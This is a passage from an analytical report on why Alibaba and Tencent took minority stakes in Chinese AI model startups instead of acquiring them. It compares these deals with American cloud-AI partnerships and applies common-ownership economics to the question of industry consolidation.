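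A minority stake, however, is much easier to undo than a takeover. If SAMR orders an investor out, it can sell its shares, but a company that has merged a startup's researchers and computers into its own may not be able to separate them. Platforms may also have worried about how a takeover would look to officials who had recently accused them of crushing smaller competitors. Managers would have little reason to say so publicly, so this motive could be stronger than it appears from the record.

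Merger review will probably matter more from 2027. If most of Zhipu's customers are in China, its revenue needs to grow by only about a tenth in 2026 to pass the 800 million yuan threshold. Moonshot hoped to reach annualized revenue of $2 billion by the end of the year, although much of that would come from abroad. A takeover of either company would then need approval in advance, and SAMR would have to consider that Alibaba and Tencent make competing models.

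Price explains little about why Alibaba bought stakes rather than whole companies in the early deals. It could have afforded all of Moonshot, which was worth $2.5 billion when Alibaba invested in February 2024, but that would have been a large bet on one young company. Alibaba spread around $1.6 billion over Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu instead, and got large stakes in two leading startups and a small one in a third for much less than the price of one takeover.

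By late 2026, high prices had become a serious obstacle to acquisitions. Moonshot was worth about $50 billion and DeepSeek more than $90 billion. Even without a premium, buying Moonshot would have cost Alibaba almost as much as its three-year plan for cloud and AI hardware. Smaller companies were still affordable. Tencent and two venture capital firms bought back Manus for $2 billion in August, and other investors soon joined them. Manus raised another $500 million in October, according to Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*.

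The founders' position is the most convincing explanation for 2023 and 2024. They had left good jobs to build their own companies, and several investors were competing to fund them. At MiniMax and DeepSeek, the founders held enough votes to block a hostile takeover. A buyer would also have needed the founders to stay, as Meituan's experience with OneFlow suggests. But the evidence is indirect, because no public report describes a tiger's founder turning down a specific takeover offer.

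It is harder to explain why neither Alibaba nor Tencent took over Baichuan or 01.AI after the two startups gave up competing in general-purpose models. By then the founders had more reason to sell, the price should have been modest, and SAMR would have had little competition to protect. But Alibaba and Tencent had large research teams of their own by that point, and probably saw little use in buying a developer that had fallen behind.

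## Comparison with American partnerships

Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Amazon and Google each own part of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. All three investors run large cloud computing businesses and sell AI models of their own, as Alibaba and Tencent do. The American deals involve much more money and much larger commitments to buy computing power. They have also become less exclusive since 2025, so they are now more like the Chinese deals than they were when Alibaba began investing.

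### The American stakes

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. OpenAI (2025) put Microsoft's stake after this change at about 27%, worth $135 billion. The stake would have been 32.5% without OpenAI's recent funding rounds, which implies that those rounds gave new investors about 17% of the company. Microsoft still reported about 27% in January 2026, according to Game Industry Library (2026), but OpenAI has raised more money since, so the stake is probably smaller now. By the end of 2025 Microsoft had paid OpenAI $11.7 billion of the $13 billion it had promised.

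Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google owned 13.4%, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Amazon had invested about $18 billion and Google about $33 billion, including $10 billion at the listing price. At that price, Amazon's shares were worth $161 billion and Google's were worth $147 billion.

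These percentages are not quite comparable with Microsoft's, which also counts shares that OpenAI has yet to issue. In *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) counted 13.2 billion existing Anthropic shares, or 18.1 billion including employees' options and similar claims. Amazon has about 11% of the larger total. Its convertible notes, which are loans it can exchange for shares, would raise its stake to 19%.

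Amazon and Google both agreed to limits on their stakes in Anthropic. Amazon can convert its notes only while it owns no more than 12% of the company. By the ordinary count, Amazon already owns more than that, so the contract presumably uses a broader count. Google's contract capped its stake at 15%, according to court documents that Fortune (2026) describes. No such cap is known for Alibaba, which bought about 36% of Moonshot within a year of the startup's founding.

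Investors report these gains very differently. Between January and September 2026, Amazon reported gains of $62.9 billion on its stakes in private companies, mostly on Anthropic. Microsoft records a share of OpenAI's results and does not revalue its stake at each new price, so it reported a gain of only $6.5 billion on OpenAI in the year to June 2026, after a loss of $4.8 billion the year before. Most of Microsoft's gain came from dilution, like the "deemed disposals" in Alibaba's accounts.

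### The terms side by side

| Feature | Microsoft in OpenAI | Amazon in Anthropic | Google in Anthropic | Alibaba in Moonshot | Tencent in DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake | About 27% (January 2026) | 14.6% | 13.4% | Probably 20–26% (August 2026) | About 4% |
| Money | $13 billion promised | About $18 billion | About $33 billion | Over 8 billion yuan ($1.1 billion) | About 20 billion yuan ($3 billion) |
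| Computing | OpenAI to buy $250 billion more | Anthropic to buy at least $110 billion | Anthropic to buy at least $121.3 billion | Credits for almost half of the 2024 investment | No deal known |
| Exclusivity | Ended in April 2026, but products launch first on Microsoft's cloud | Anthropic uses several clouds | Anthropic uses several clouds | None known | None known |
| Share of revenue | 20% until 2030, up to a cap | Fee on sales through its cloud | Fee on sales through its cloud | Not public | Not public |
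| Rights to technology | License until 2032 | No general license known | No general license known | Open weights, other rights not public | Open weights, other rights not public |
| Votes | Not public, but a nonprofit controls OpenAI | None | None | Not public | None reported |
| Investor's own models | MAI | Nova | Gemini | Qwen | Hunyuan |
| Stakes in the startup's rivals | Anthropic | OpenAI ($50 billion planned) | Not in OpenAI | Four other tigers | Five tigers |
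| State shareholders in the startup | Abu Dhabi's MGX | Funds from Singapore and Abu Dhabi | Funds from Singapore and Abu Dhabi | China Mobile | National AI fund and state companies |

"None known" in the Chinese columns means that no such term has been made public, though one may exist. Alibaba's contract with Moonshot, for example, might include a minimum amount of cloud spending, early access to new models or a veto over deals with other clouds. A fair comparison of exclusivity, technology rights and vetoes will not be possible until Moonshot publishes a prospectus, at the earliest. MiniMax's disclosures allow a better comparison of votes and computing.

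The American contracts are only partly public too. Anthropic published 33 exhibits with its October 2026 listing application, but *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that large parts were blacked out. The missing terms include chip prices, the revenue targets Anthropic must meet to receive some of Google's money, and the amounts of computing capacity tied to Amazon's money.

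The best source on the earlier contracts is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition authority. The FTC used its legal powers to obtain internal documents from all five companies. The report describes the terms as they stood in September 2024, though the published version omits many details. No Chinese authority has published anything similar.

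### Computing and customers

FTC staff found that in 2024 the American startups had to spend a large part of each investment on the investor's cloud. The staff called this circular spending and noted that it could reduce the investor's potential losses. The arrangement lowers the investor's real costs, much as Alibaba's credits do.

The startups have since promised to spend several times what the investors put in:

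OpenAI and Microsoft: $250 billion ÷ $13 billion = 19

Anthropic and Amazon: $110 billion ÷ $18 billion = 6

Anthropic and Google: $121.3 billion ÷ $33 billion = 4

These contracts run for years, and OpenAI's $250 billion commitment is in addition to earlier purchases. Most of the money will have to come from customers and other investors. Anthropic must pay its minimum amounts whether or not it uses the computing capacity.

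MiniMax's agreement with Alibaba caps its payments to Alibaba Cloud at amounts totaling $1.2 billion between 2026 and 2028, about three times Alibaba's investment, but MiniMax could spend much less. It is unknown whether Moonshot has promised Alibaba a minimum level of spending.

American AI startups are also far bigger customers of their investors than Chinese ones are. Bishop (2026) reports in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. That was almost as much as Microsoft had paid into OpenAI by the end of 2025. Moonshot and MiniMax together spent about $275 million on Alibaba Cloud in half a year, so Microsoft's quarterly revenue from OpenAI was roughly 70 times what Alibaba earned per quarter from the two startups combined.

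Microsoft receives a direct share of OpenAI's sales. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, a press report from April 2026, puts the share at 20%. Under new terms that month, OpenAI will keep paying it through 2030, up to an undisclosed total. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own sales.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft keep a fee when their cloud customers buy Claude. Lichtenberg reports that such sales made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and about 44% between January and September 2026. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that these arrangements let the cloud providers see its prices and commercial terms.

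There is no evidence that Alibaba brings its startups as many customers as American investors bring theirs. Alibaba paid MiniMax $341,000 in 2025, about 0.4% of MiniMax's revenue, though this excludes any sales MiniMax may have made through Alibaba's marketplace. The Chinese startups therefore seem to rely on their investors mainly for computing, whereas American startups also rely on theirs for customers.

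### Technology, votes and rival models

Microsoft has unusually broad rights to OpenAI's technology, including a license to its models and products through 2032. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft could also use the confidential methods behind the models until 2030, or until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as people at most work. The license was exclusive until April 2026, when Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI could offer all its products on any cloud.

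Alibaba needs no such license to obtain the weights of Kimi or DeepSeek, because anyone can download them. It may still need Moonshot's agreement to sell access to Kimi K3, and it cannot learn from the weights how a company trained a model. FTC staff found that companies in the American partnerships could, to varying degrees, share engineers, training data and information about how models performed. If Alibaba gets similar access to Moonshot's methods, that could help Qwen more than the weights do.

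The American investors have little formal control. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, as Tencent's in DeepSeek reportedly don't. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share, held by a company belonging to the seven founders, with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A separate trust elects a majority of the directors. Even if Amazon's and Google's shares carried ordinary votes, the two together would have only about 14%:

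28% × 49.9% = 14%

Anthropic's restriction on investors is weaker than DeepSeek's in one respect. Anthropic's non-voting shares generally gain a vote when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer, while DeepSeek's first outside investors cannot sell for five years.

OpenAI's nonprofit foundation still controls the company, although Microsoft owns 27% of it (Fortune, 2025). MiniMax's founders keep control through shares that carry ten votes each. Startups in both countries have sold large stakes to platforms without giving up control, although Alibaba's rights in Moonshot could be an exception.

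All the investors also compete with the startups they fund. For years Microsoft relied mainly on OpenAI for its most important models. In autumn 2025 it introduced its first foundation model trained entirely in-house, according to Microsoft's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). That October OpenAI announced that Microsoft could "now" pursue AGI alone or with other partners, which implies their earlier contract restricted it. Alibaba has developed Qwen the whole time it has been investing in startups, and there is no sign that a startup ever asked it to limit that work.

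### What American and British authorities decided

The FTC's staff raised three possible problems. A cloud company might favor its partner startup when chips are scarce, the startup might find it costly to switch cloud providers, and the cloud company might learn secrets that help it build competing products. Some of the companies' internal documents mentioned a possible full takeover of the startup. The staff did not judge whether anyone had broken the law.

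Two of the five FTC commissioners partly dissented when the agency voted to release the report (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025). One of them, Andrew Ferguson, became the agency's chair three days later. In August 2025, the law firm Troutman still considered the report's significance uncertain (*Cloud and Competition Policy*, 2025). The FTC has not publicly challenged any of the three investments.

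After winning a case against Google over its search business, the US Justice Department asked the court in November 2024 to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. It dropped the request in March 2025, saying that a forced sale could have unintended effects on a changing market.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed all three partnerships but did not open a full merger investigation into any of them. In September 2024 it found that Amazon's deal fell outside its powers because Anthropic's British sales and the companies' combined market share were too small. In November it decided that Google had not gained "material influence" over Anthropic, the lowest level of control that British merger law covers.

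The CMA's March 2025 decision on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI was a closer call. The CMA found that Microsoft had probably had material influence over OpenAI since 2019, but that this had not grown into control of OpenAI's commercial policy. This was partly because OpenAI had become less dependent on Microsoft for computing. The CMA added that its decision did not rule out competition concerns about the partnership.

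These decisions resemble the outcome in China, where no review of a platform's stake in a model startup has become public. China's exemption for startups with low revenue would have covered most such deals, much as low British sales exempted Amazon's deal in Britain. But the British authority published its reasons, so companies know that it considers a startup's dependence on an investor's computing resources when it decides who influences the startup. Alibaba and Moonshot have no comparable Chinese decision to consult.

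### Did Alibaba copy Microsoft?

Alibaba could have been following Microsoft's example when it bought into Zhipu in September 2023. Microsoft had been investing in OpenAI for four years by then, and ChatGPT had just shown how valuable such a stake could be. Like Microsoft, Alibaba bought shares in a company that would then need a great deal of computing from its cloud.

Microsoft concentrated on one startup, OpenAI, obtained exclusive rights and built its main AI products on OpenAI's models. Alibaba, by contrast, invested in five competing startups within about six months and had already launched its own chatbot. It apparently did not seek, or failed to get, the exclusivity that made OpenAI so useful to Microsoft.

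Google's and Amazon's investments are a closer match. Google was developing its own models when, according to the FTC report, it put $550 million into Anthropic in 2023 and agreed to add up to $2 billion. Amazon announced its first Anthropic investment in the same month that Alibaba invested in Zhipu, so Alibaba had no time to learn from the results. More likely, all three cloud companies saw the same opportunity. Alibaba differed by paying partly in credits instead of cash.

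Microsoft has since moved closer to Alibaba's approach. It trains its own models and paid $1 billion for Anthropic shares at the November listing, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that Amazon said in 2026 that it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. American platforms now also own shares in competing startups, though in fewer of them than Alibaba or Tencent do.

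### Are Chinese startups less tied to one investor?

In 2023 and 2024, a Chinese startup with several platforms as shareholders looked freer than OpenAI, which depended on Microsoft for both money and computing power. The contrast with Anthropic was weaker even then, because both Amazon and Google had invested in it.

By late 2026 Anthropic was probably less dependent on any one platform than Moonshot was. It has promised Microsoft at least $47.2 billion, on top of its commitments to Amazon and Google. The three clouds' shares of these minimum amounts are:

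Google: $121.3 billion ÷ $278.5 billion = 44%

Amazon: $110 billion ÷ $278.5 billion = 39%

Microsoft: $47.2 billion ÷ $278.5 billion = 17%

The shares are approximate because the contracts cover different periods. Anthropic also leases chips from Broadcom for about $125 billion over five years, which gives it a large supply that it does not rent from cloud providers.

Moonshot's shareholders include Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan, but only Alibaba is known to supply it with computing at scale. Having several platforms as investors helps a startup raise money and may stop one of them from dominating its board. It does much less to protect the startup if its main computing supplier raises prices or runs short of chips. MiniMax is less exposed to that risk because it buys computing from several cloud providers.

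OpenAI's recent history suggests that a second investor is more useful to a startup if it can also replace part of what the first one supplies. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing in October 2025. Amazon, which has a huge cloud of its own, then offered OpenAI both computing and money. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal, according to Directions on Microsoft, but it took no legal action and gave up its remaining exclusivity in April. Tencent could do for Moonshot what Amazon did for OpenAI only if it had enough spare chips.

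The American startups are more tightly bound by their spending commitments. If demand for Claude fell sharply, Anthropic would still owe Amazon and Google their minimum payments, whereas MiniMax could cut its spending on Alibaba Cloud. The claim that Chinese startups are less tied to one investor is therefore partly right about contracts, at least in MiniMax's case, but mostly wrong about the supply of computing power.

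### Is the state the main difference?

State investors own shares in AI startups in both countries. Singapore's state investment fund GIC co-led Anthropic's May 2026 funding round, and Singapore's Temasek and Abu Dhabi's MGX also took part, according to Anthropic (2026). The US government is not among the named investors. Singapore and Abu Dhabi do not regulate Anthropic in its home country, whereas the governments behind the Chinese funds can also be a startup's regulator, landlord and customer.

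The claim fits Zhipu best, since city funds kept it going after the platforms had stopped buying shares. But at Moonshot, Alibaba owns a far larger share than China Mobile does. If state shareholders sold all their shares in Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek, little would change in how those companies get computing power or how the platforms treat them.

The Chinese state matters more through its power to approve deals. Officials pressed Moonshot to move its parent company to China and reportedly told it not to accept American money without permission. Anthropic has faced nothing quite like that. But these measures mostly affected who could buy Moonshot's shares and where it could list, and they came after Alibaba and Tencent had acquired their stakes.

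The difference in scale matters at least as much. Amazon and Google have put about $51 billion into Anthropic alone, roughly 30 times what Alibaba had spent on Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu by July 2026. Anthropic's size and revenue allow it to sign large contracts with several cloud providers at once, and they compete for its business.

The American government may have more influence over the computing deals than any other government. Its export rules are the main reason Moonshot still needed Alibaba's chips when it had billions of dollars in cash. Without those rules, Moonshot could buy chips or rent them abroad, as its American competitors can, and Alibaba would lose much of its bargaining power.

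## Whether shared ownership leads to consolidation

Two of the seven startups have stopped competing in general-purpose models since 2023, but no platform has taken over any of the seven. Shared ownership could still reduce the number of independent developers in less visible ways. A platform might compete less hard against a startup it partly owns, or stop supporting the weaker startups in its portfolio. Economists have studied such effects for decades, mostly in American industries, and disagree about how large they are.

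### How a stake changes the investor's incentives

Suppose Qwen wins a customer from Moonshot, and the customer is worth 100 yuan of profit to either company. If Alibaba owns a share β of Moonshot, it gains 100 yuan from Qwen but loses β of the profit that Moonshot would have made:

Alibaba's net gain = 100 × (1 − β)

If Alibaba owns 15% of Moonshot, roughly the lowest press estimate, it gains 85 yuan. At 20% it gains 80, and at the 36% it held in early 2024 it would have gained 64. Alibaba still benefits from winning the customer, but a larger stake gives it less reason to spend heavily on doing so. For example, a discount that costs 82 yuan per customer is worth offering at 15% but not at 20%.

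Alibaba's cloud business adds to this effect. Suppose Moonshot would have bought computing from Alibaba to serve the customer, and Alibaba would have made 30 yuan on it. Alibaba's net gain with a 20% stake then falls from 80 yuan to 50, so the cloud contract matters more than the shares. This holds only if Alibaba cannot sell the same computing to someone else, and it probably can when chips are as scarce as they were in 2026.

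### Ownership and control

A stake affects the startup's own behavior only if the investor has some influence over it. Salop and O'Brien (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, developed a framework that separates the two. The central formula gives the weight that company j puts on the profit of its rival k:

λ_jk = Σ_i γ_ij β_ik ÷ Σ_i γ_ij β_ij

Here β_ik is the share of company k that investor i owns, and γ_ij is investor i's control over company j. The sums run over all of company j's investors. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2020), in *Theory and Measurement of Common Ownership*, derive the formula by assuming that each investor cares about the value of all its holdings and that managers try to please investors in proportion to their influence. The weight is 0 when company j ignores its rival's profit, and 1 when it values a yuan of that profit as much as a yuan of its own,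 as if the two had merged.

Alibaba owns and controls all of Qwen. If it also owns 20% of Moonshot, Qwen's weight on Moonshot is:

(1 × 0.20) ÷ (1 × 1) = 0.20

This is the same 20 yuan in 100 as before. The weight in the other direction depends on Alibaba's influence over the startup, which is easiest to examine at MiniMax because its votes are public. After the January 2026 listing, Yan Junjie had about 25.9% of the shares and 72.1% of the votes, while Alibaba had about 12.5% and 3.7%. If votes measure control, MiniMax's weight on Qwen is roughly:

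(0.037 × 1) ÷ (0.721 × 0.259 + 0.037 × 0.125) = 0.19

The calculation leaves out the other shareholders, who barely change the result. But other measures of control give very different answers:

| Assumption about control of MiniMax | MiniMax's weight on Qwen's profit |
|---|---|
| Control matches the number of shares | More than 1 |
| Control matches the number of votes | About 0.19 |
| Yan decides everything | 0 |

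The first result is implausible because it implies that MiniMax would put more weight on Qwen's profit than on its own. The last is the most realistic, since a founder with 72% of the votes rarely has to defer to anyone.

Tencent's non-voting stake in DeepSeek works the same way. If Tencent owns 4% of DeepSeek, it has slightly less reason to take business from DeepSeek. But DeepSeek has no reason to compete less with Tencent's Hunyuan, because the stake gives Tencent no votes.

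The formula also suggests that startups with a shared investor have little reason to compete less aggressively with one another. Even if votes measure control, MiniMax's weight on Moonshot is only about 0.04, because Alibaba owns all of Qwen but only about a fifth of Moonshot.

### The evidence from other industries

The best-known study of common ownership is about American airlines. The same investment funds are large shareholders in many of them. In 2018 José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu found that fares were higher on routes where competing airlines had more owners in common. They used a merger between two asset managers to check that ownership was affecting fares and not the reverse.

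Azar, Schmalz and Tecu's measure combined ownership with the airlines' market shares, which led to a long dispute. *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry* (Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi, 2022) recalculated it with artificial data. The measure's link to fares survived with real market shares and artificial ownership, but disappeared with real ownership and artificial market shares. The paper concluded that market shares had produced the original result. *A Refutation of "Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects in the Airline Industry"* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu) argued in reply that the artificial data did not hold market shares fixed as intended, because they were strongly correlated with the real ones.

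The airline results also depend on how control is measured. Dennis and colleagues found that the link to fares was no longer statistically significant when they assumed that investors influence managers by threatening to sell their shares instead of by voting. Daniel O'Brien, who helped develop the original framework, argues in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2019) that the empirical work is not tied closely enough to economic theory.

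More recent research has not settled the question. Azar and Vives (2025), in *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, find that fares rise when airlines share more owners with each other, but fall when they share more owners with companies in other industries. Alibaba's stakes could similarly lower AI prices, because its shopping and delivery businesses benefit from cheap AI.

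The most relevant evidence comes from startups. *Common Ownership* (Ederer and Tecu, 2025), a review by two economists, one of whom co-wrote the disputed airline study, describes research on venture capital firms that own several competing drug startups. These investors sometimes withhold money from startups that have fallen behind, or redirect their research. That reduces the number of competitors, but the same research suggests it also makes innovation more efficient. The review also cites a study in which common ownership made generic drug makers less likely to enter a market.

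Unlike the airline funds and the venture capital firms, Alibaba and Tencent sell competing products. American merger guidelines call a stake in a competitor cross-ownership. Such a stake gives a platform a stronger motive to protect its own business than an investment fund has, but the founders' voting power often leaves the platform with less influence than a venture capital firm has.

### The price war of May 2024

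Chinese developers began cutting the price of access to their models in May 2024, just after Alibaba bought its stakes in five of them. The table gives the lowest headline price each company announced for a million input tokens. The models differed in quality, so the prices are only roughly comparable.

| Company | Date | Price per million input tokens | Stakes in model startups at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
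| DeepSeek | May 6 | 1 yuan | None |
| Zhipu | May 11 | 1 yuan, down from 5 | None known |
| ByteDance | May 15 | 0.8 yuan | None known |
| Alibaba | May 21 | 0.5 yuan, down from 20 | Five tigers |
| Baidu | May 21 | Free for two smaller models | None known |
| Tencent | May 22 | Free for its smallest model | Several tigers |

Companies without stakes in their rivals started the price war, as the theory predicts. But Alibaba, which had the largest stakes, then cut one of its prices by about 97% and charged less than ByteDance. Its shares in Moonshot and MiniMax may have affected its incentives, but they did not keep it out of a price war that hurt both startups.

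Alibaba could afford to lose money on access to Qwen if it brought new customers to its cloud. It also had to respond to competition from ByteDance, in which it held no stake. Alibaba might have cut prices further without its stakes in AI startups, but there is no way to observe that.

The startups had no cloud business to make up for such low prices. Kai-Fu Lee said reckless price cuts would hurt everyone, and 01.AI kept charging 20 yuan per million tokens for its best model.

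Prices have since both risen and fallen. DeepSeek doubled its input price for V3 and quadrupled the output price in February 2025, when an introductory discount ended. That September it cut its prices by more than half. Zhipu raised the price of its coding subscription by at least 30% in February 2026.

Shared ownership is a poor explanation for these price increases. DeepSeek had no platform shareholders in 2025, and Zhipu's platform shareholders had only small stakes. Strong demand and scarce chips explain the increases better. By July 2026 Moonshot was turning away new subscribers, so it had little reason to lower its prices.

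### How many developers are left

There is no official count of companies training frontier models in China. Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, said in late 2023 that the country had 238 large models, but most were small or built on other companies' work. The table counts only the six tigers, DeepSeek and the five main platforms. It includes a company if it was training its own general-purpose models to compete with the best in China.

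| | End of 2023 | Early 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startups | 7 | 5 or 6 | 5 |
| Platforms | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 11 | 9 or 10 | 10 |

The middle column is uncertain because 01.AI dropped out in January 2025 and Baichuan over the following months. Meituan joined the platforms when it released LongCat in September 2025. Adding other companies that train large models, such as Huawei and Xiaomi, would raise the totals.

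The number of developers has hardly changed, but the platforms now make up half of them, up from about a third. The count does not measure how users are divided among the companies.

### How 01.AI and Baichuan left the race

01.AI stopped for reasons other than poor models. In October 2024 its Yi-Lightning model ranked sixth on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. In early January 2025 the company announced a joint laboratory with Alibaba's cloud business, and much of the team that trained its models and ran its computing infrastructure moved to Alibaba.

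Lee denied rumors that Alibaba was buying 01.AI. He said only the largest technology companies could afford to keep training ever larger models, and that 01.AI would focus on smaller models and business software. By March, it was selling a platform that used DeepSeek's models.

This is the closest a platform and one of the tigers have come to merging. Alibaba gained experienced researchers without buying the company, and 01.AI stopped competing with Qwen at the frontier. The outcome resembles the venture capital research's finding that shared investors move resources away from startups that are falling behind. Still, there is no evidence that Alibaba used its shares to force the change, and Lee's explanation is plausible. A startup without the money to train its next model might have made the same deal with a cloud company that had no stake in it.

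In July 2024, Baichuan raised 5 billion yuan at a valuation of about 20 billion yuan from investors that included Alibaba, Tencent and funds backed by Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. It had already begun work on medical AI, and in early 2025 it cut the team that served financial companies. In a letter to employees that April, Wang Xiaochuan said Baichuan had tried to do too much and would now concentrate on medicine. Several co-founders left around this time.

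Neither Alibaba nor Tencent is known to have pushed Baichuan toward medicine. The change benefited both by removing a competitor to their own models, Qwen and Hunyuan. But a company trying to protect its own models would have had more reason to restrain Moonshot, and Alibaba kept giving Moonshot money and chips.

### What decided which startups survived

Platform money, technical results and access to other sources of capital could each explain why five startups are still competing and two are not.

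| Startup | Platform money by the end of 2024 | State funds and stock market | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Yes | City funds, listed January 2026 | Competing |
| MiniMax | Yes | City fund, listed January 2026 | Competing |
| Moonshot | Yes | China Mobile from 2026, listing planned | Competing |
| StepFun | Yes | City funds, listing suspended | Competing |
| DeepSeek | No | State investors from 2026, listing planned | Competing |
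| Baichuan | Yes | City funds in 2024, not listed | Medical AI |
| 01.AI | Yes | None known, not listed | Smaller models and business software |

Funding from the big platforms does not distinguish the startups that survived from those that dropped out. Both startups that dropped out had it, and DeepSeek went without it for three years. Funding after the first round may have mattered more, because Alibaba kept buying shares in Moonshot and MiniMax but is not known to have made a comparable later investment in 01.AI. But investors usually put more money into companies that are already doing well, so the later investments could be as much a result of success as a cause of it.

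Technical results are a better explanation. DeepSeek's R1 raised the standard for every Chinese developer in early 2025, and both departures came at about that time. Moonshot recovered from a difficult year by releasing stronger models, which attracted developers and then investors. Liu and Guan reported that DeepSeek's success made it seem possible to compete with as few as 2,000 chips. That should have encouraged smaller companies, but DeepSeek was also giving its model away, which made good but weaker models much harder to sell.

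This explanation does not fully account for what happened at 01.AI. The company gave up about three months after Yi-Lightning, one of its best results, because it also needed to be able to pay for its next model.

Stock markets cannot explain the two departures, since no tiger listed until January 2026, but they have helped the remaining startups keep competing. Dina (2026), in *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months*, put Zhipu's value at $80 billion in June. At that price, Zhipu could raise $4 billion by selling a 5% stake, without money from a platform. State funds played a similar role at Zhipu in 2025, but they did not keep Baichuan competing in general-purpose AI.

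Each of the three explanations fits a different stage. Platform money helped most of the startups get started, technical results largely decided which ones could keep attracting investors, and public markets and state funds made some of the survivors less dependent on platforms. This account rests on only seven companies, so one different outcome could change it.

### The investment in Kling

The platforms have also begun to invest in one another's AI businesses. Kuaishou, a short-video company that competes with Douyin, owns Kling, a leading video-generation model. In July 2026 it agreed to sell part of Kling to outside investors at a pre-money valuation of $15 billion. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu all took part, although each has its own video models.

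The terms come from Kuaishou's *Discloseable Transactions and Connected Transactions in Relation to the Subscription* (2026), a notice to the Hong Kong stock exchange. The percentages below assume that Kling issues all its planned shares, including those for employees.

| Investor | Amount | Share of Kling | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's cloud business | 1.36 billion yuan (about $200 million) | 1.11% | 0.87% |
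| Tencent, through two companies | 1.36 billion yuan | 1.11% | 0.87% |
| Baidu | 341 million yuan (about $50 million) | 0.28% | 0.22% |

Other shareholders have a smaller percentage of the votes than of the shares because Kling's chief executive, Gai Kun, holds shares with ten votes each. His 3% of the company carries almost 24% of the votes. Kuaishou would keep about 68% of Kling and more than half of the votes.

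Stakes this small should barely affect competition. For every 100 yuan of profit that Alibaba's video models took from Kling, Alibaba would lose about 1 yuan through its stake, and it could not make Kling compete less with it. Certain important decisions need the consent of new investors who together supplied more than half of the new investment. The three platforms supplied at most about a sixth, so they could not give or block that consent by themselves.

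Tencent's position is different because it already owns at least 10% of Kuaishou. Its look-through stake in Kling is therefore at least:

10% × 68.3% + 1.1% = 7.9%

Most of Tencent's interest in Kling comes from this older investment in the parent company, Kuaishou. Tencent is also connected to Kuaishou's board through a director who holds positions at Tencent and who did not vote on the sale. Alibaba and Baidu are not known to have such a connection.

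If Kling has not listed by October 2031 at the latest, its investors can generally require it to buy back their shares at the original price plus 8% simple interest a year. After five years, Alibaba could claim about 1.9 billion yuan. This protection makes the investment look more like a financial bet than an attempt to gain control.

ByteDance, whose Seedance video models compete with Kling, is not listed as an investor. The other platforms may have wanted to strengthen a rival to ByteDance, but the notice does not include their reasons. Yicai Global's *China's Kuaishou to Spin Off Kling AI, Seek Up to USD3 Billion* also lists several state-backed funds among the buyers, so the platforms were part of a much larger group.

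The Kling deal increases cross-ownership without reducing the number of developers. Kuaishou had owned all of Kling, which will now have outside shareholders and possibly its own listing.

### Forecasts of consolidation

People in the industry have predicted for years that only a few developers would survive. In October 2024 Robin Li said that about 1% of AI companies would stand out after the bubble burst. He was talking about the whole industry and gave no date, so the forecast is hard to test.

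In March 2025, Kai-Fu Lee predicted that DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance would eventually be the only Chinese model developers left. Lee knew the business well, but his company, 01.AI, had just stopped competing with them, and the forecast made that decision look sensible.

The three companies Lee named did have the three most popular AI apps in China a year later. His forecast has been much less accurate about developers so far. Zhipu and MiniMax have gone public, and in July 2026 Moonshot released a model that ranked above Alibaba's on several measures. Lee set no deadline, so he could still be right.

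Liu and Guan reported in June 2025 that the market generally expected Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to become China's AI giants. That forecast leaves room for developers beyond these three, because the platforms can dominate cloud services and consumer apps while startups continue to train leading models. However, the forecast gave too little weight to DeepSeek.

None of these forecasts named a particular merger. High valuations and founder control make most of the five remaining startups hard to buy, and StepFun looks like the most plausible exception. It had the lowest revenue of the three startups with published figures for 2025, and suspending its listing removed one way to raise money. If it ran short of money, Tencent, already a shareholder, would be a possible buyer, but Shanghai's state funds would probably have a say in any sale. StepFun could also give up training the largest models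 without selling itself, as 01.AI did.
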